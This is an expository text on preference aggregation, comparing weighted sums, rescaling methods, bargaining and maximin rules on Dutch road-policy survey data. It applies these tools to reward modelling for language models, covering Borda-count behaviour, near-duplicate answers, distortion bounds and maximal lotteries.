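Differences in noise between the classes can change the result of Contest B. If the safety-focused class's choices contain twice as much noise as the others', its utilities in the common unit are twice the published ones. Its loss is then 2.50 per person instead of 1.25, and policy 7 wins by 1.62 to 1.54. Policy 7 wins whenever the class's utilities are multiplied by more than about 1.91. Contest A's result is less sensitive to this scaling, because policy 3 would win only if we cut the safety-focused class's utilities by more than half.

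We don't know the true ratio. Since the model counts consistent disagreement within a class as noise, a class containing nearly two-thirds of the sample may have more noise than a smaller one. If so, the published figures understate how much the majority cares.

Adding the raw estimates also gives more influence to people who answer consistently, though consistency is a poor reason to give it. If every member of a class always chose the policy with the lower tax, the estimate of their tax weight would grow without limit and could dominate any sum. People who answered carelessly would lose influence even if the outcome mattered more to them.

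### Ways of choosing a unit

One remedy is to rescale each class's utilities before adding them. The *equal-range* method sets every class's worst option to 0 and its best to 1:

rescaled utility = (utility − lowest utility) / (highest utility − lowest utility)

The published utilities of the best and worst Dutch policies are 6.90 units apart for the tax-focused class, 9.25 for the safety-focused class and 7.69 for the time-focused class. In Contest B, the equal-range method therefore shrinks the majority's preference more than the minorities'. Policy 11 wins by 0.21 to 0.09, a wider relative margin than before.

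Because the utilities are linear, this is like giving everyone 100 points to divide among the four effects. The tax-focused class gives 74 points to tax. The safety-focused class gives 42 to injuries, 30 to deaths, 21 to tax and 7 to travel time. The method assumes that getting the best option instead of the worst matters equally to everyone. It removes the advantage of answering consistently, but someone with a mild interest in roads gets as many points as someone whose livelihood depends on them.

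*Relative utilitarianism* applies the equal-range method to individuals' VNM utilities and then adds the rescaled utilities. Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens showed in 1999 that it is the only rule that satisfies certain conditions resembling weakened versions of Arrow's. Under one of these conditions, removing an option doesn't change the result if everyone regards that option as equivalent to some lottery over the remaining ones. This is weaker than Arrow's independence condition, so removing other options can still change the result.

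They matter a great deal in Contest B. If only policies 7 and 11 are on the list, each class's favourite gets 1 and the other policy gets 0. The sum is then a majority vote, and policy 7 wins. Adding the present situation doesn't help policy 11, because every class ranks it between the other two. Adding policy 3 instead makes policy 11 win again, as it did under the Borda count. If the list includes the best and worst of the 16 policies, adding or removing the others doesn't change the result of Contest B under equal range.

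The *equal-variance* method gives every class's utilities the same spread around their average:

rescaled utility = (utility − average utility) / standard deviation of the utilities

Equal variance takes account of all the options, not just the two extremes, and assumes that every class has the same total amount at stake, as measured by variance. It gives less of an advantage than equal range to a class that cares about only one effect. In Contest B, the tax-focused class's preference counts about 3.9 times as much per person as the safety-focused class's, compared with 5.3 times under equal range. Like equal range, equal variance depends on which policies are on the list, and it reduces to a majority vote when the list contains only policies 7 and 11.

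Another approach expresses every class's utilities in terms of something outside the model, such as money. One unit of the tax variable is €300 a year, so the conversion is

value in euros = 300 × utility gap / size of the class's tax weight

Each member of the safety-focused class would need about €390 a year to make up for policy 11, while the policy is worth about €580 to each member of the tax-focused class and €1,170 to each member of the time-focused class. All four calculations choose policy 11 from the full list of 16 policies.

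| Method | Tax-focused gap, for 11 | Safety-focused gap, for 7 | Time-focused gap, for 11 | Total for 11 | Total for 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published utilities | 4.94 | 1.25 | 3.99 | 1.54 | 0.81 |
| Equal range | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Equal variance | 1.88 | 0.48 | 1.84 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Money | €579 | €388 | €1,174 | €333 | €251 |

The totals are averages per person across the whole population. In Contest A, all four methods choose policy 7.

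Using money assumes that an extra euro is worth the same to everyone. This is doubtful if the tax-focused class minds taxes so much because its members are poor. The method would then give their other wishes less weight because they are poor. The result is also fairly close, and policy 7 would win if a euro were worth a third more to the safety-focused class than to the other classes.

Researchers could instead use risk as the anchor, asking how much extra risk of death each person would accept in return for a policy and assuming that a given risk is equally bad for everyone. The Dutch survey did not ask this, but its weights on national traffic deaths show the danger of giving the most influence to the classes that care least about the anchor. If we divided each class's utilities by its weight on deaths, a time-focused person's preference in Contest B would count about 12 times as much as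 a safety-focused person's, compared with about three times in the published figures.

These methods reach the same result from different assumptions, which makes the case for policy 11 stronger than the raw sum alone does. A designer who chooses one of them is still making an interpersonal comparison and should be able to defend it.

### From moral uncertainty to population shares

Martinho and colleagues took their weighted sum from work on *moral uncertainty*, which asks how one person should act when unsure which moral theory is right. In the book *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend *maximising expected choiceworthiness* as the default answer. A theory's *choiceworthiness* for an option is the strength of the reasons it gives for choosing that option. The decision-maker's *credence* in a theory is how probable she thinks it is that the theory is right. The rule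 picks the option with the highest

expected choiceworthiness = sum over all theories of (credence × choiceworthiness under that theory)

In one of the book's examples, Alice can spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on bed nets that protect children against malaria, and is unsure how much she owes to distant strangers. Suppose she has 80% credence in a theory that favours the meal by 1 unit and 20% credence in another that favours the nets by 10. Multiplying each theory's units by her credence in it gives 0.8 for the meal and 2.0 for the nets, so the nets win even though she thinks the theory favouring them is much less likely to be right. This calculation requires the two theories to share a unit. For theories that measure strength of reasons but share no unit, MacAskill and colleagues propose *variance voting*, which puts the theories on a common scale by giving their values equal variance.

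To apply the formula to a society, Martinho and colleagues replaced the credence in each theory with the share of people who hold it. They describe this share as the probability that a randomly chosen person adheres to the theory, whereas Alice uses the probability that the theory is *right*. If half of the time-focused commuters moved abroad, or if the survey included cyclists, the shares would change, but the time-focused view would be no less likely to be correct.

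The popularity of a moral claim can still be evidence that it is right, but the share of respondents who endorse it need not equal the probability that it is right. Suppose that 64 of the 99 respondents endorse a claim and 35 reject it, that both answers seemed equally likely beforehand, and that each respondent judges independently with a 60% chance of being right. By Condorcet's reasoning, the odds in favour of the claim are 1.5<sup>29</sup>, or more than 100,000 to one, so the credence should be almost 100%, even though only 65% of respondents endorse the claim. If respondents do no better than chance, their answers provide no evidence, and the credence should stay at 50%.

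The weighted sum therefore needs a different justification when it combines people's preferences. The most natural one is that each person should count equally. The sum is then a rule for sharing influence among people who may gain or lose, not a way to handle one person's doubt. No one loses merely because Alice acts against a theory she half believes, but when a government chooses policy 11, the safety-focused class loses. Its members can ask why the minorities' gains justify their loss, and an answer based on probability would not address their complaint.

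### When the weights change with the option

Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, also treat credences as a stand-in for population shares, but they let the weights change with the situation. In their example, a firefighting robot in a hospital can save either a store of scarce insulin or an unconscious patient in another room. The country is under blockade, so many people could die if the insulin is lost. But the robot has little computing power, and its forecast of the blockade's length is unreliable.

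The robot consults two theories. *Act utilitarianism* judges each act by its consequences, while *two-level utilitarianism* follows moral rules where it has them and otherwise calculates consequences. The two-level theory has a rule that supports saving the patient but none about the insulin, yet both theories rank saving the insulin higher. The theories start with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Szabo and Modgil cut a theory's weight to a tenth for any option it judges by unreliable calculation, then rescale each option's weights to add up to 1.

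| | Score for insulin | Weight for insulin | Score for patient | Weight for patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 4 | 0.40 | 3 | 0.87 |
| Weighted total | 2.20 | | 2.61 | |

The robot saves the patient, although both theories prefer saving the insulin. This violates the Pareto condition. Szabo and Modgil prove that the same can happen with a broad class of rules, including expected choiceworthiness, whenever the context can freely change each option's weights.

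They argue that this is acceptable because it is a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. In their example, women had a higher admission rate than men in each department of the University of California, Berkeley, but a lower rate overall, because more of them applied to departments that rejected most applicants.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because an admission rate of zero has a definite meaning, while the zero point of a moral theory's scores may be arbitrary. If we subtract 3 from both of two-level utilitarianism's scores, its preference for the insulin stays as strong, but the weighted totals become 1 for the insulin and 0 for the patient, and the Pareto violation disappears. With fixed weights, such a subtraction could never change the winner. When the weights vary between options, the rule requires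 us to compare the levels of scores as well as the differences between them.

The idea is even harder to defend when the weights represent people. Every Dutch class prefers policy 11 to policy 3, and policy 3 causes more deaths. Yet a system could give nearly all the weight to the safety-focused class when scoring policy 11 and to the time-focused class when scoring policy 3. With the published utilities, policy 11 would score about 2.3 and policy 3 about 2.9. The system would choose policy 3 only because it weighted the classes differently for each policy. A better response to an unreliable forecast is to correct the forecast and keep the weights fixed. A weighted sum with fixed positive weights always satisfies the Pareto condition, because if every class's utility is higher, the total must be higher too.

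## What happens when one model is trained on everyone's preferences

A self-driving car that is about to crash has no time to add up the utilities of everyone it might affect, but its designers can do this beforehand and install a single model of what people want. Developers of language models do something similar when they train one reward model on many people's judgements.

### Averaging 1.3 million people

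Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) made an early attempt in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*. They used 18,254,285 answers from 1,303,778 visitors to the Moral Machine experiment on self-driving cars to build a system for choosing between outcomes when every technical and legal way of avoiding the choice has failed.

They described each outcome by 23 numbers, including whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally, and how many belonged to each of 20 types, such as girl, elderly man or dog. For each visitor they estimated a weight for each number, much as Martinho and colleagues did for the Dutch classes, though with a different assumption about random error. They then averaged the 1.3 million sets of weights. In a dilemma, the system scores each outcome with the average weights and picks the one with the highest score.

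This method is also a weighted sum, but over individuals instead of classes, and it has the same problem with units. The individual estimates are also rough, because each visitor answered about 14 questions, fewer than the number of weights to estimate. In a simulation with only ten features, weights estimated from 30 answers per person led to the same collective choice as the true weights 84.3% of the time. With 100 answers per person, this rose to 92.4%.

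Noothigattu and colleagues also proved that many voting rules, including majority rule and the Borda count, agree once people's preferences have been averaged into one model. They treat the averaged model as a population whose members differ only by random error. In such a population, the outcome with the highest average score wins or ties under every rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike and never penalises an option for moving up a ballot. The rules agree only because the averaging has already removed the real disagreement between people.

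As a check, the researchers compared the system's choices with a Borda count over rankings drawn from the individual models. The two matched in 98.2% of test cases with two outcomes and 95.1% of those with ten. Both rates are high, but they do not measure whether the same people lose every time.

### What a minority gets from an average

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined that question in a simple model with two groups, a majority and a minority. Everyone in a group has the same weights. Each group's weights form an arrow, or vector, whose direction shows how much each effect matters relative to the others. All these arrows have the same length. The difference between two options is also an arrow, and a group prefers the first option if that arrow points within 90° of the group's own. Feffer and colleagues assume that these difference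 arrows are equally likely to point in any direction.

The minority's share of the disputes it wins then follows in three steps:

- Two groups whose vectors are φ degrees apart disagree about φ/180 of all pairs of options. These pairs are the disputes.
- The average vector lies between the two, so in every dispute it agrees with one group or the other.
- The average disagrees with the majority on a fraction of pairs equal to the angle between them, divided by 180. All of these are disputes that the minority wins.

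Dividing the third quantity by the first gives

minority's share of disputes = (angle between average and majority) / (angle between minority and majority)

Suppose the minority is 30% of the population and its vector is at right angles to the majority's. The average has a length of 0.7 in the majority's direction and 0.3 in the minority's, so it is 23.2° from the majority's vector. The minority wins 23.2/90, or about 26%, of disputes. If the vectors are instead 150° apart, the minority's vector points mostly in the opposite direction to the majority's and cancels part of it. The average then has a length of 0.44 in the majority's direction and 0.15 at right angles to it, so it is only 18.8° from the majority's vector.

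| Angle between the groups | Angle between average and majority | Disputes won by a 30% minority |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 8.9° | 29.6% |
| 90° | 23.2° | 25.8% |
| 150° | 18.8° | 12.5% |

A minority always gets less than its share of the population, and the shortfall is largest when the groups disagree most.

The Dutch classes' weights are closer together than this, 52° to 57° apart, because all the classes dislike higher taxes, longer journeys, injuries and deaths. The pooled weights are 14° from those of the safety-focused class, 40° from those of the time-focused class and 47° from those of the tax-focused class. If differences between policies were equally likely in every direction, the pooled model's ranking would differ from the safety-focused class's on 8% of pairs, from the time-focused class's on 22% and from the tax-focused class's on 26%.

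The results so far assume that both groups answer honestly. Feffer and colleagues next let each group report any vector it likes, and look for a *pure equilibrium*, a pair of reports where neither group could do better by changing only its own. The majority can always find a report that makes the average point exactly where it wants, whatever the minority reports, so it wins every dispute in any pure equilibrium. With a 30% minority, such an equilibrium exists whenever the groups are less than 154.6° apart, which covers all three rows of the table. The minority reports a vector at right angles to the majority's true one, and the majority shifts its own report 25° in the opposite direction, so that the average matches the majority's true direction. If the groups are further apart than 154.6°, no pure equilibrium exists.

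Each member of a group would have to know the sizes of the groups and the direction of the average, but members would not need to conspire. Visitors answering a few dilemmas on a website are unlikely to know either of these things. The result is more worrying when organised interests know that the system will bind them.

Using the median of each weight instead of the mean removes the incentive to exaggerate in this two-group model, but the majority then wins every dispute, even when everyone is honest. In the Dutch case, the median weights would be those of the safety-focused class because it contains more than half the people. Following one person picked at random would give each group influence in proportion to its size and no reason to lie, but critics object that this leaves too much to chance.

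### Why reward models produce a Borda count

Developers of language models do not usually estimate separate weights for each person. They pool annotators' choices between pairs of outputs and fit one reward, r, to each output. The usual formula is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which has the same logit form as the Dutch analysis:

P(output A preferred to output B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r(A) − r(B))</sup>)

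Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when annotators disagree, the fitted rewards rank outputs by their Borda scores. An output's Borda score is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation to Ernst Zermelo, who published it in a 1929 paper on scoring tournaments.

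The proof starts from the best fit, where no small change to an output's reward can improve the match with the data. At that point, the model's predicted average win rate for each output must equal the output's actual average win rate. A higher reward always means a higher predicted average win rate, so an output that wins more often must have a higher reward. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons that cover every pair, and a reward model that can give each output any score.

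Suppose a language model can recommend policy 3, 7 or 11, and annotators vote the way their Dutch classes do. With policy 3's reward set to zero, the fit is as follows.

| Recommendation | Average win rate against the other two | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Policy 11 | 67.7% | 1.59 |
| Policy 7 | 64.6% | 1.49 |
| Policy 3 | 17.7% | 0 |

Policy 11 gets the highest reward, as it did in the three-policy Borda count. The fitted model implies that 52% of people prefer policy 11 to policy 7, although only 35% do. One reward per policy cannot match all three votes, so the fit is less accurate on the vote between 11 and 7.

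Preprocessing the preference data can reverse the result. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers first take a majority vote on each pair and discard the size of the majority as noise. Reward learning then follows the *Copeland rule*, which ranks outputs by how many of these majority votes they win. In Contest B, Policy 7 wins both of its votes and so gets the highest reward.

Neither version reliably protects people with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a federal aid programme for poorer students. Training on all users' pooled choices teaches the assistant to mention the grants less, which saves most users a little time but deprives low-income students of information they need. The researchers also reasonably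 caution that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

Its proposed remedy starts with detecting the disagreement, by having the reward model estimate a range of scores for each output instead of a single score. The researchers tried this on a dataset in which half of the comparisons concerned helpfulness and half harmlessness. Differences between the outputs explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness half and 77% for the harmlessness half, but only 53% when the two were combined. A developer could use such a drop as a warning that a single score is hiding a conflict, though the drop would not show how to resolve it.

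### How optimisation enlarges a majority

When developers train a language model to earn a high reward, they usually add a penalty for straying too far from the original model. If this training reaches its theoretical optimum, Halpern and colleagues show, the result is

new probability of an output ∝ original probability × e<sup>β × reward</sup>

where β measures how strongly training pursues the reward relative to the penalty.

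If a model can recommend only policy 7 or policy 11, and 65% of annotators prefer policy 7, the fitted reward for policy 7 is higher by ln(0.65/0.35), or 0.62. If the original model was equally likely to recommend either, the trained model's odds of recommending policy 7 are the annotators' odds, 0.65/0.35, raised to the power β.

| β | Policy 7 | Policy 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 35% |
| 2 | 78% | 22% |
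| 5 | 96% | 4% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 0.2% |

At β = 5, the model recommends policy 11 only 4% of the time, although 35% of annotators prefer it and the reward model recorded that split correctly. Population-proportional training is meant to keep the recommendations at 65–35. The result also depends on the original model: if it recommended policy 11 nine times out of ten, training at β = 5 would raise policy 7's share to only 71%.

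Strong optimisation also magnifies the effect of small errors in the reward. In the three-policy example, policy 11's lead of 0.10 came entirely from how annotators ranked policy 3. At β = 5 and equal starting odds, that lead gives policy 11 about 62% of recommendations and policy 7 about 38%, although nearly two-thirds of annotators prefer policy 7.

### Near-duplicates and the learned reward

Language models often produce many versions of the same answer, and these copies can change the result of a Borda count. If the annotators also see a lightly reworded version of policy 7, policy 11 loses to both versions. Its average win rate falls to 56.9%, while each version of policy 7 averages 59.7%. Policy 7 now has the highest reward, even though no annotator's preferences have changed.

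Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that the standard method has this weakness even when the copies are only approximate. In an example with text, they had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, answer the request "Describe Paris" and play three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Descriptions of romance earned the highest average reward in the original data, but descriptions of art earned the highest after the researchers added near-duplicates.

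Their remedy weights each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Copies fall in the same region, so they share its weight. If the two versions of policy 7 each counted half, policy 11 would return to first place. In the Paris experiment, the weighted method gave each topic roughly the same reward with and without the duplicates.

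The remedy depends on how the designer measures closeness between answers, because its proof assumes that people feel almost the same about answers that are close together. A measure based only on wording could break that assumption by treating "build the bypass" and "don't build the bypass" as near-duplicates. Procaccia and colleagues also say their case study does not show how common the problem is in practice, since ordinary answers about Paris may not fall so neatly into topics.

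### How a unanimous preference can lose

If every annotator prefers one output to another, a Borda count always ranks the preferred output higher. Real reward models can fail to do this because they calculate scores from features of the text rather than scoring each output independently. Adjusting the model to fit one comparison better may therefore make it fit others worse.

In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved this for rewards that are a weighted sum of fixed features. The failure affects the Bradley–Terry method and a broad class of other methods that minimise a penalty for wrong predictions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the proof uses a pair of options that differ by a vanishingly small amount.

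In a small example that uses the same technique, answers vary in detail and accuracy. Everyone prefers more accuracy, but people care much more about detail, which 60% like and 40% dislike.

| Answer | Detail | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 1 |
| D | 3 | Very slightly above 1 |

When two answers differ in detail, the more detailed one wins by 60% to 40%, whether the difference is one step or three. A weighted sum can't reproduce this, because three steps of detail must add three times as much reward as one. The best fit compensates by penalising accuracy, which the most detailed answers have in common, so detail gets a weight of about 0.20 and accuracy about −0.10. Answer C therefore scores above answer D, although every annotator prefers D. Comparing C with D hardly affects the fit, because the two answers are almost identical.

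Most reward models are more flexible than this. According to Halpern and colleagues, later work by Hollender and Kraiczy extended the result to richer kinds of model, so flexibility alone does not remove the problem. The theorems prove that failures can happen but do not show how often they do. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm for weighted-sum rewards that violated unanimity and majority preferences less often than the Bradley–Terry method on both synthetic and real preference data. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) studies the same kind of problem in a setting where the distances between options carry information.

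### What pairwise votes cannot reveal

In the examples so far, annotators always chose the option their class prefers. If they answered with the randomness that the logit formula assumes, their votes would contain some information about how strongly they feel, because someone with a weak preference would often choose the option they like less.

This information fades quickly as preferences get stronger. In Contest B, the time-focused class prefers policy 11 by 3.99 units and would vote for it 98% of the time. If its preference were twice as strong, that figure would rise to 99.97%. Policy 11's share of the total vote would rise by only 0.4 percentage points, but its total in the weighted sum would rise from 1.54 to 2.40. A slight change elsewhere in the population could hide the difference in votes.

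Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that even an unlimited number of pooled comparisons is sometimes not enough to identify the output with the highest average utility. Procaccia and colleagues found that any method's estimate of average reward can be arbitrarily wrong, even with only two annotators and two options.

A method that cannot find the best output might still find a good one. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how far short of the best a method can fall. It scales everyone's utilities to lie between 0 and 1. A method's *distortion* is the largest possible ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. With a distortion of 4, average utility could be as little as a quarter of the best achievable.

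The bounds depend on η, which measures how reliably people choose what they prefer. If η is 8, someone choosing between their best and worst possible options picks the best one 99.97% of the time. An η of 8 is realistic for the Dutch data, where each class's utilities span 7 to 9 units.

If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(η/2) × (1 + e<sup>−η</sup>) / (1 − e<sup>−η</sup>)

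which is almost exactly η/2 when η is large. The proof uses a population that looks evenly divided. With η at 8, suppose just under 4% of people value option A at 1 and every other option at 0. The rest value A at 0 and every other option at 0.01. Each vote between A and another option then splits 50–50, because the few reliable votes for A balance a very slight lean the other way among everyone else. The other options also tie with one another. Nothing in the pooled votes distinguishes A, yet its average utility is four times that of any other option.

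| Method | Worst-case distortion with no penalty for change | At η = 8 | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | At least about η/2 | At least 4 | At least about η/2 |
| Nash learning | About η/2 | 4 | About η/2 |
| RLHF | At most about η<sup>2</sup>/4, and at least about η when η is large | At most 16 | Can grow exponentially with η |

RLHF does much worse once the penalty for straying from the original model applies. Suppose annotators mostly see comparisons with an excellent answer, C, that the original model almost never gives. Nearly everyone finds answer A slightly useful and answer B useless, but a tiny minority loves B. A and B both lose to C almost every time, but the few people who love B can make it lose slightly less often than A, so the fitted reward model gives B the higher reward. The penalty keeps the model from switching to C, so it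 learns to give B, even though nearly everyone prefers A. If certain answers tend to appear together in comparisons, the loss in usefulness has no upper limit.

These are worst cases, and results on ordinary data may be much better. But Gölz and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by users' votes, uses the same fitting method. It also shows new and highly ranked models more often than others, and this kind of uneven sampling can distort the result.

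### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

Nash learning from human feedback, the other method in the table, compares outputs in pairs instead of compressing the votes into one score per output. The model and a rival each generate an output, and a preference model predicts which one more people would favour. The model trains against versions of itself until no rival's outputs would win more than half the time on average.

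With a fixed list of options and no penalty, this gives a *maximal lottery*, a set of probabilities with the same property. For the cycle in Anna, Bram and Carla's votes, it gives each plan a probability of one-third. Any plan chosen with certainty would lose to one of the others by two votes to one.

RLHF handles such a cycle badly. All three plans have the same Borda score, so their rewards should be equal, and chance differences in training can decide which plan the model favours. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports a simulation with three colours in which RLHF produced a model that always gave one arbitrary colour, while a method based on maximal lotteries produced one that gave each colour about 33% of the time. The paper also cites a 2020 result by Brandl and Brandt that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic voting system satisfying Arrow's axioms.

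The maximal lottery does not help a persistent minority, though, because if one option beats every other in a majority vote, the lottery chooses it with certainty. In the Dutch case that option is policy 7, in both contests and whether or not policy 3 is on the list. Nash learning has the better worst-case guarantee about average utility, but this does not ensure a better result in each case. In Contest B it picks the policy with the lower weighted sum, while RLHF with policy 3 on the list picks the one with the higher sum. The lottery also only partly solves the problem of copies, since exact duplicates leave its choice unchanged but near-duplicates can still affect it.

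### Two answers from the same person

Developers could avoid some of these limits by asking each annotator more than one question and recording which answers came from the same person. In one population choosing between policy 7 and policy 11, everyone might be indifferent and answer at random. In another, half the people might strongly prefer policy 7 and half strongly prefer policy 11. One answer per person produces a 50–50 split in both, so no analysis of the votes can tell them apart. The difference matters for any rule that accounts for how badly some people do, because either policy would hurt half of the second population and nobody in the first.

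Suppose each person also chooses between policy 7 and policy 3, and that people in the divided population who favour policy 11 also favour policy 3 over policy 7. Nearly everyone in the divided population then chooses policy 7 both times or rejects it both times, compared with only half of the indifferent population. Each question still splits 50–50 overall, so we can detect the two camps only by comparing each person's two answers.

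Halpern and colleagues describe two studies that prove a general version of this. Under certain assumptions about how preferences depend on an output's features, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify which types of people the population contains and how common each is. A developer could then apply any rule that needs this information, including one that multiplies utilities instead of adding them. Asking people to choose the best of three outputs can provide similar information. The time people take to answer may also indicate how strongly they feel.

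Collecting more answers from each person helps only if the method uses the fact that those answers came from the same person. Gölz and colleagues show that their lower limit of about η/2 still applies to RLHF and Nash learning when each person makes several comparisons, because both methods use only the pooled totals. By contrast, the latent class model used the links among each commuter's 16 answers to identify the Dutch classes.

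## Rules that favour the worst-off class, and bargaining

A weighted sum can leave one class with almost nothing if the other classes gain enough. People who object to this can use a rule that takes account of how each class does, as well as the total.

*Maximin* picks the option whose worst-off class has the highest utility. If one road plan gives three classes utilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, and another gives them 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, maximin picks the first because 0.3 is more than 0.2. Because only the minimum counts, maximin would rank a plan giving 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9 equal to the first, although it is better for two classes and worse for none. *Leximin* breaks such ties by comparing the second worst-off classes, then the third, and so on.

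The philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known argument for putting the worst off first. He argued that people choosing principles for their society without knowing their own place in it would protect themselves against the worst place. A simpler argument is that a class that a policy leaves badly off has more to complain about than one that misses a further improvement, and adding members to the second class doesn't make any one member's complaint stronger. However, Rawls identified the worst off by their share of things like income and liberties, while the Dutch figures measure how far people get their way on road policy, so a rich motorist who hates taxes could be among the worst off in the Dutch figures.

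The *Nash product*, from John Nash's 1950 work on bargaining, multiplies the classes' gains over a baseline. Raising one class's gain from 0.2 to 0.4 increases the product as much as raising another's from 0.4 to 0.8, because each change doubles it. A class with a small gain therefore gets some priority, but large gains for other classes can still outweigh its losses unless its gain falls to zero. The classes' utilities also don't need a common unit, because doubling all of one class's utilities doubles the product for every option and leaves the ranking the same.

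### Counting classes or counting people

We can apply these rules to Contest A using the equal-range scale, which gives each class's worst policy a score of 0 and its best a score of 1. For the last column, we raise each class's score to the power of its population share before multiplying the scores together, so that each person counts once.

| | Tax-focused | Safety-focused | Time-focused | Lowest score | Product, each class once | Product, each person once |
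|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 3 | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.155 | 0.39 |
| Policy 7 | 0.22 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.046 | 0.50 |
| Policy 11 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.443 | 0.67 |

Maximin and leximin pick policy 3 over policy 7, although a 65% majority prefers policy 7, because the lowest score is 0.28 under policy 3 and 0.22 under policy 7. The survey estimates are too imprecise to support a choice based on such a small difference. If the tax-focused class's weight on deaths were −0.84 instead of −0.56, a change of less than one standard error, policy 7 would win. The result also depends on the scale. With the original utilities and no constants, the lowest utility is −1.91 under policy 7 and −2.04 under policy 3, so maximin picks policy 7. With the published figures, which include the constants, it easily picks policy 3.

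The Nash product picks policy 3 if each class counts once and policy 7 if each person counts once. Counting each class equally gives each tax-focused person between four and five times the influence of each safety-focused person. Some federations accept a similar imbalance by giving small and large states the same number of seats, on the grounds that each state is a community with its own claim to be heard. That argument is weak for the Dutch classes, which are an analyst's summary of 99 people's answers. Counting each person equally is easier to defend here, though it brings the rule closer to a majority vote. In Contest A, policy 7 would then win whenever the safety-focused class had more than about 52% of the population.

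Counting classes also makes the result depend on how finely the analyst divides people. If the analyst split the safety-focused class into three identical classes, policy 7 would win even with each class counting once. Under maximin, identical copies don't change the result, but a split that reveals a more extreme group can change it. If half of the safety-focused class scored policy 3 at 0.21 and the other half at 0.35, the lowest score under policy 3 would fall below policy 7's lowest score of 0.22, and maximin would choose policy 7 instead.

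Weighting the product by the number of people in each class avoids the problem of identical copies, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) point out in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*. Splitting a class in two does not change its total influence, because x<sup>a</sup> multiplied by x<sup>b</sup> is x<sup>a+b</sup>.

None of this affects Contest B, where policy 11 beats policy 7 under all of these rules.

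### If the classes fail to agree

In a negotiation, the baseline for the Nash product is the *disagreement point*, the outcome if talks fail. No party would accept a deal that left it worse off than that, and a party with little to lose from failure can hold out for better terms. The table above used each class's worst policy as the baseline, but if Dutch road users failed to agree, they would more likely keep the present roads.

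If the present situation were the disagreement point, policies 3, 7 and 11 would all fail, because policy 7 is worse than the present for both minorities and policies 3 and 11 are worse for the safety-focused class. Only two of the 16 policies make every class better off. One improves all four effects, and the other cuts taxes, travel time and injuries but increases deaths.

Martinho and colleagues' published figures contain a misplaced constant that would change this result. The error makes policy 11 look like a gain for all three classes, so a mediator who relied on those figures would expect the safety-focused class to accept a deal that it would refuse.

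Using the present situation as the disagreement point also favours whoever benefits from it. If today's roads are unusually dangerous for cyclists, cyclists have to offer something in return for safety that others already have. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list other possible disagreement points, including the lowest utility available to each party and a lottery whose winner imposes its favourite option.

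The choice of baseline can also change the terms of a compromise. Suppose the government may draw lots between policies 3 and 7, and each person counts once. If the baseline for each class is whichever of the two it likes less, the Nash product is highest when policy 7 has a 65% chance of winning, which equals the majority's share. If the baseline is each class's worst policy out of all 16, the product is highest at 77%. Every class then starts with a larger gain, and the product behaves more like a weighted sum.

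### Trading one decision for another

Bargaining is more useful when the classes settle several decisions together, because each class can give way on the decisions it cares less about. Suppose the ministry must make two decisions, each involving changes of the size used in the survey. The Dutch weights imply the following preferences.

| Class | Decision 1: shorter journeys and higher taxes, or the reverse | Decision 2: fewer injuries and higher taxes, or the reverse |
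|---|---|---|
| Time-focused | Shorter journeys, by 1.40 | Lower taxes, by 0.55 |
| Safety-focused | Lower taxes, by 1.28 | Fewer injuries, by 1.91 |
| Tax-focused | Lower taxes, by 4.88 | Lower taxes, by 4.70 |

If the time-focused and safety-focused classes tossed a coin for each decision, each would on average get half of what it had at stake. They can do better by trading, so that the time-focused class gets its way on the first decision and the safety-focused class on the second. The time-focused class then gets 72% of its stake and the safety-focused class gets 60%.

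But this deal raises taxes twice, which is the worst possible result for the tax-focused class. If that class joins the negotiation, and the baseline is each class's worst combination, its gain from the deal is zero, which makes the Nash product zero too. Lower taxes both times is the only combination that gives every class a gain, so it has the highest Nash product and becomes the outcome instead. The result can therefore depend more on who takes part than on how skilfully the parties trade.

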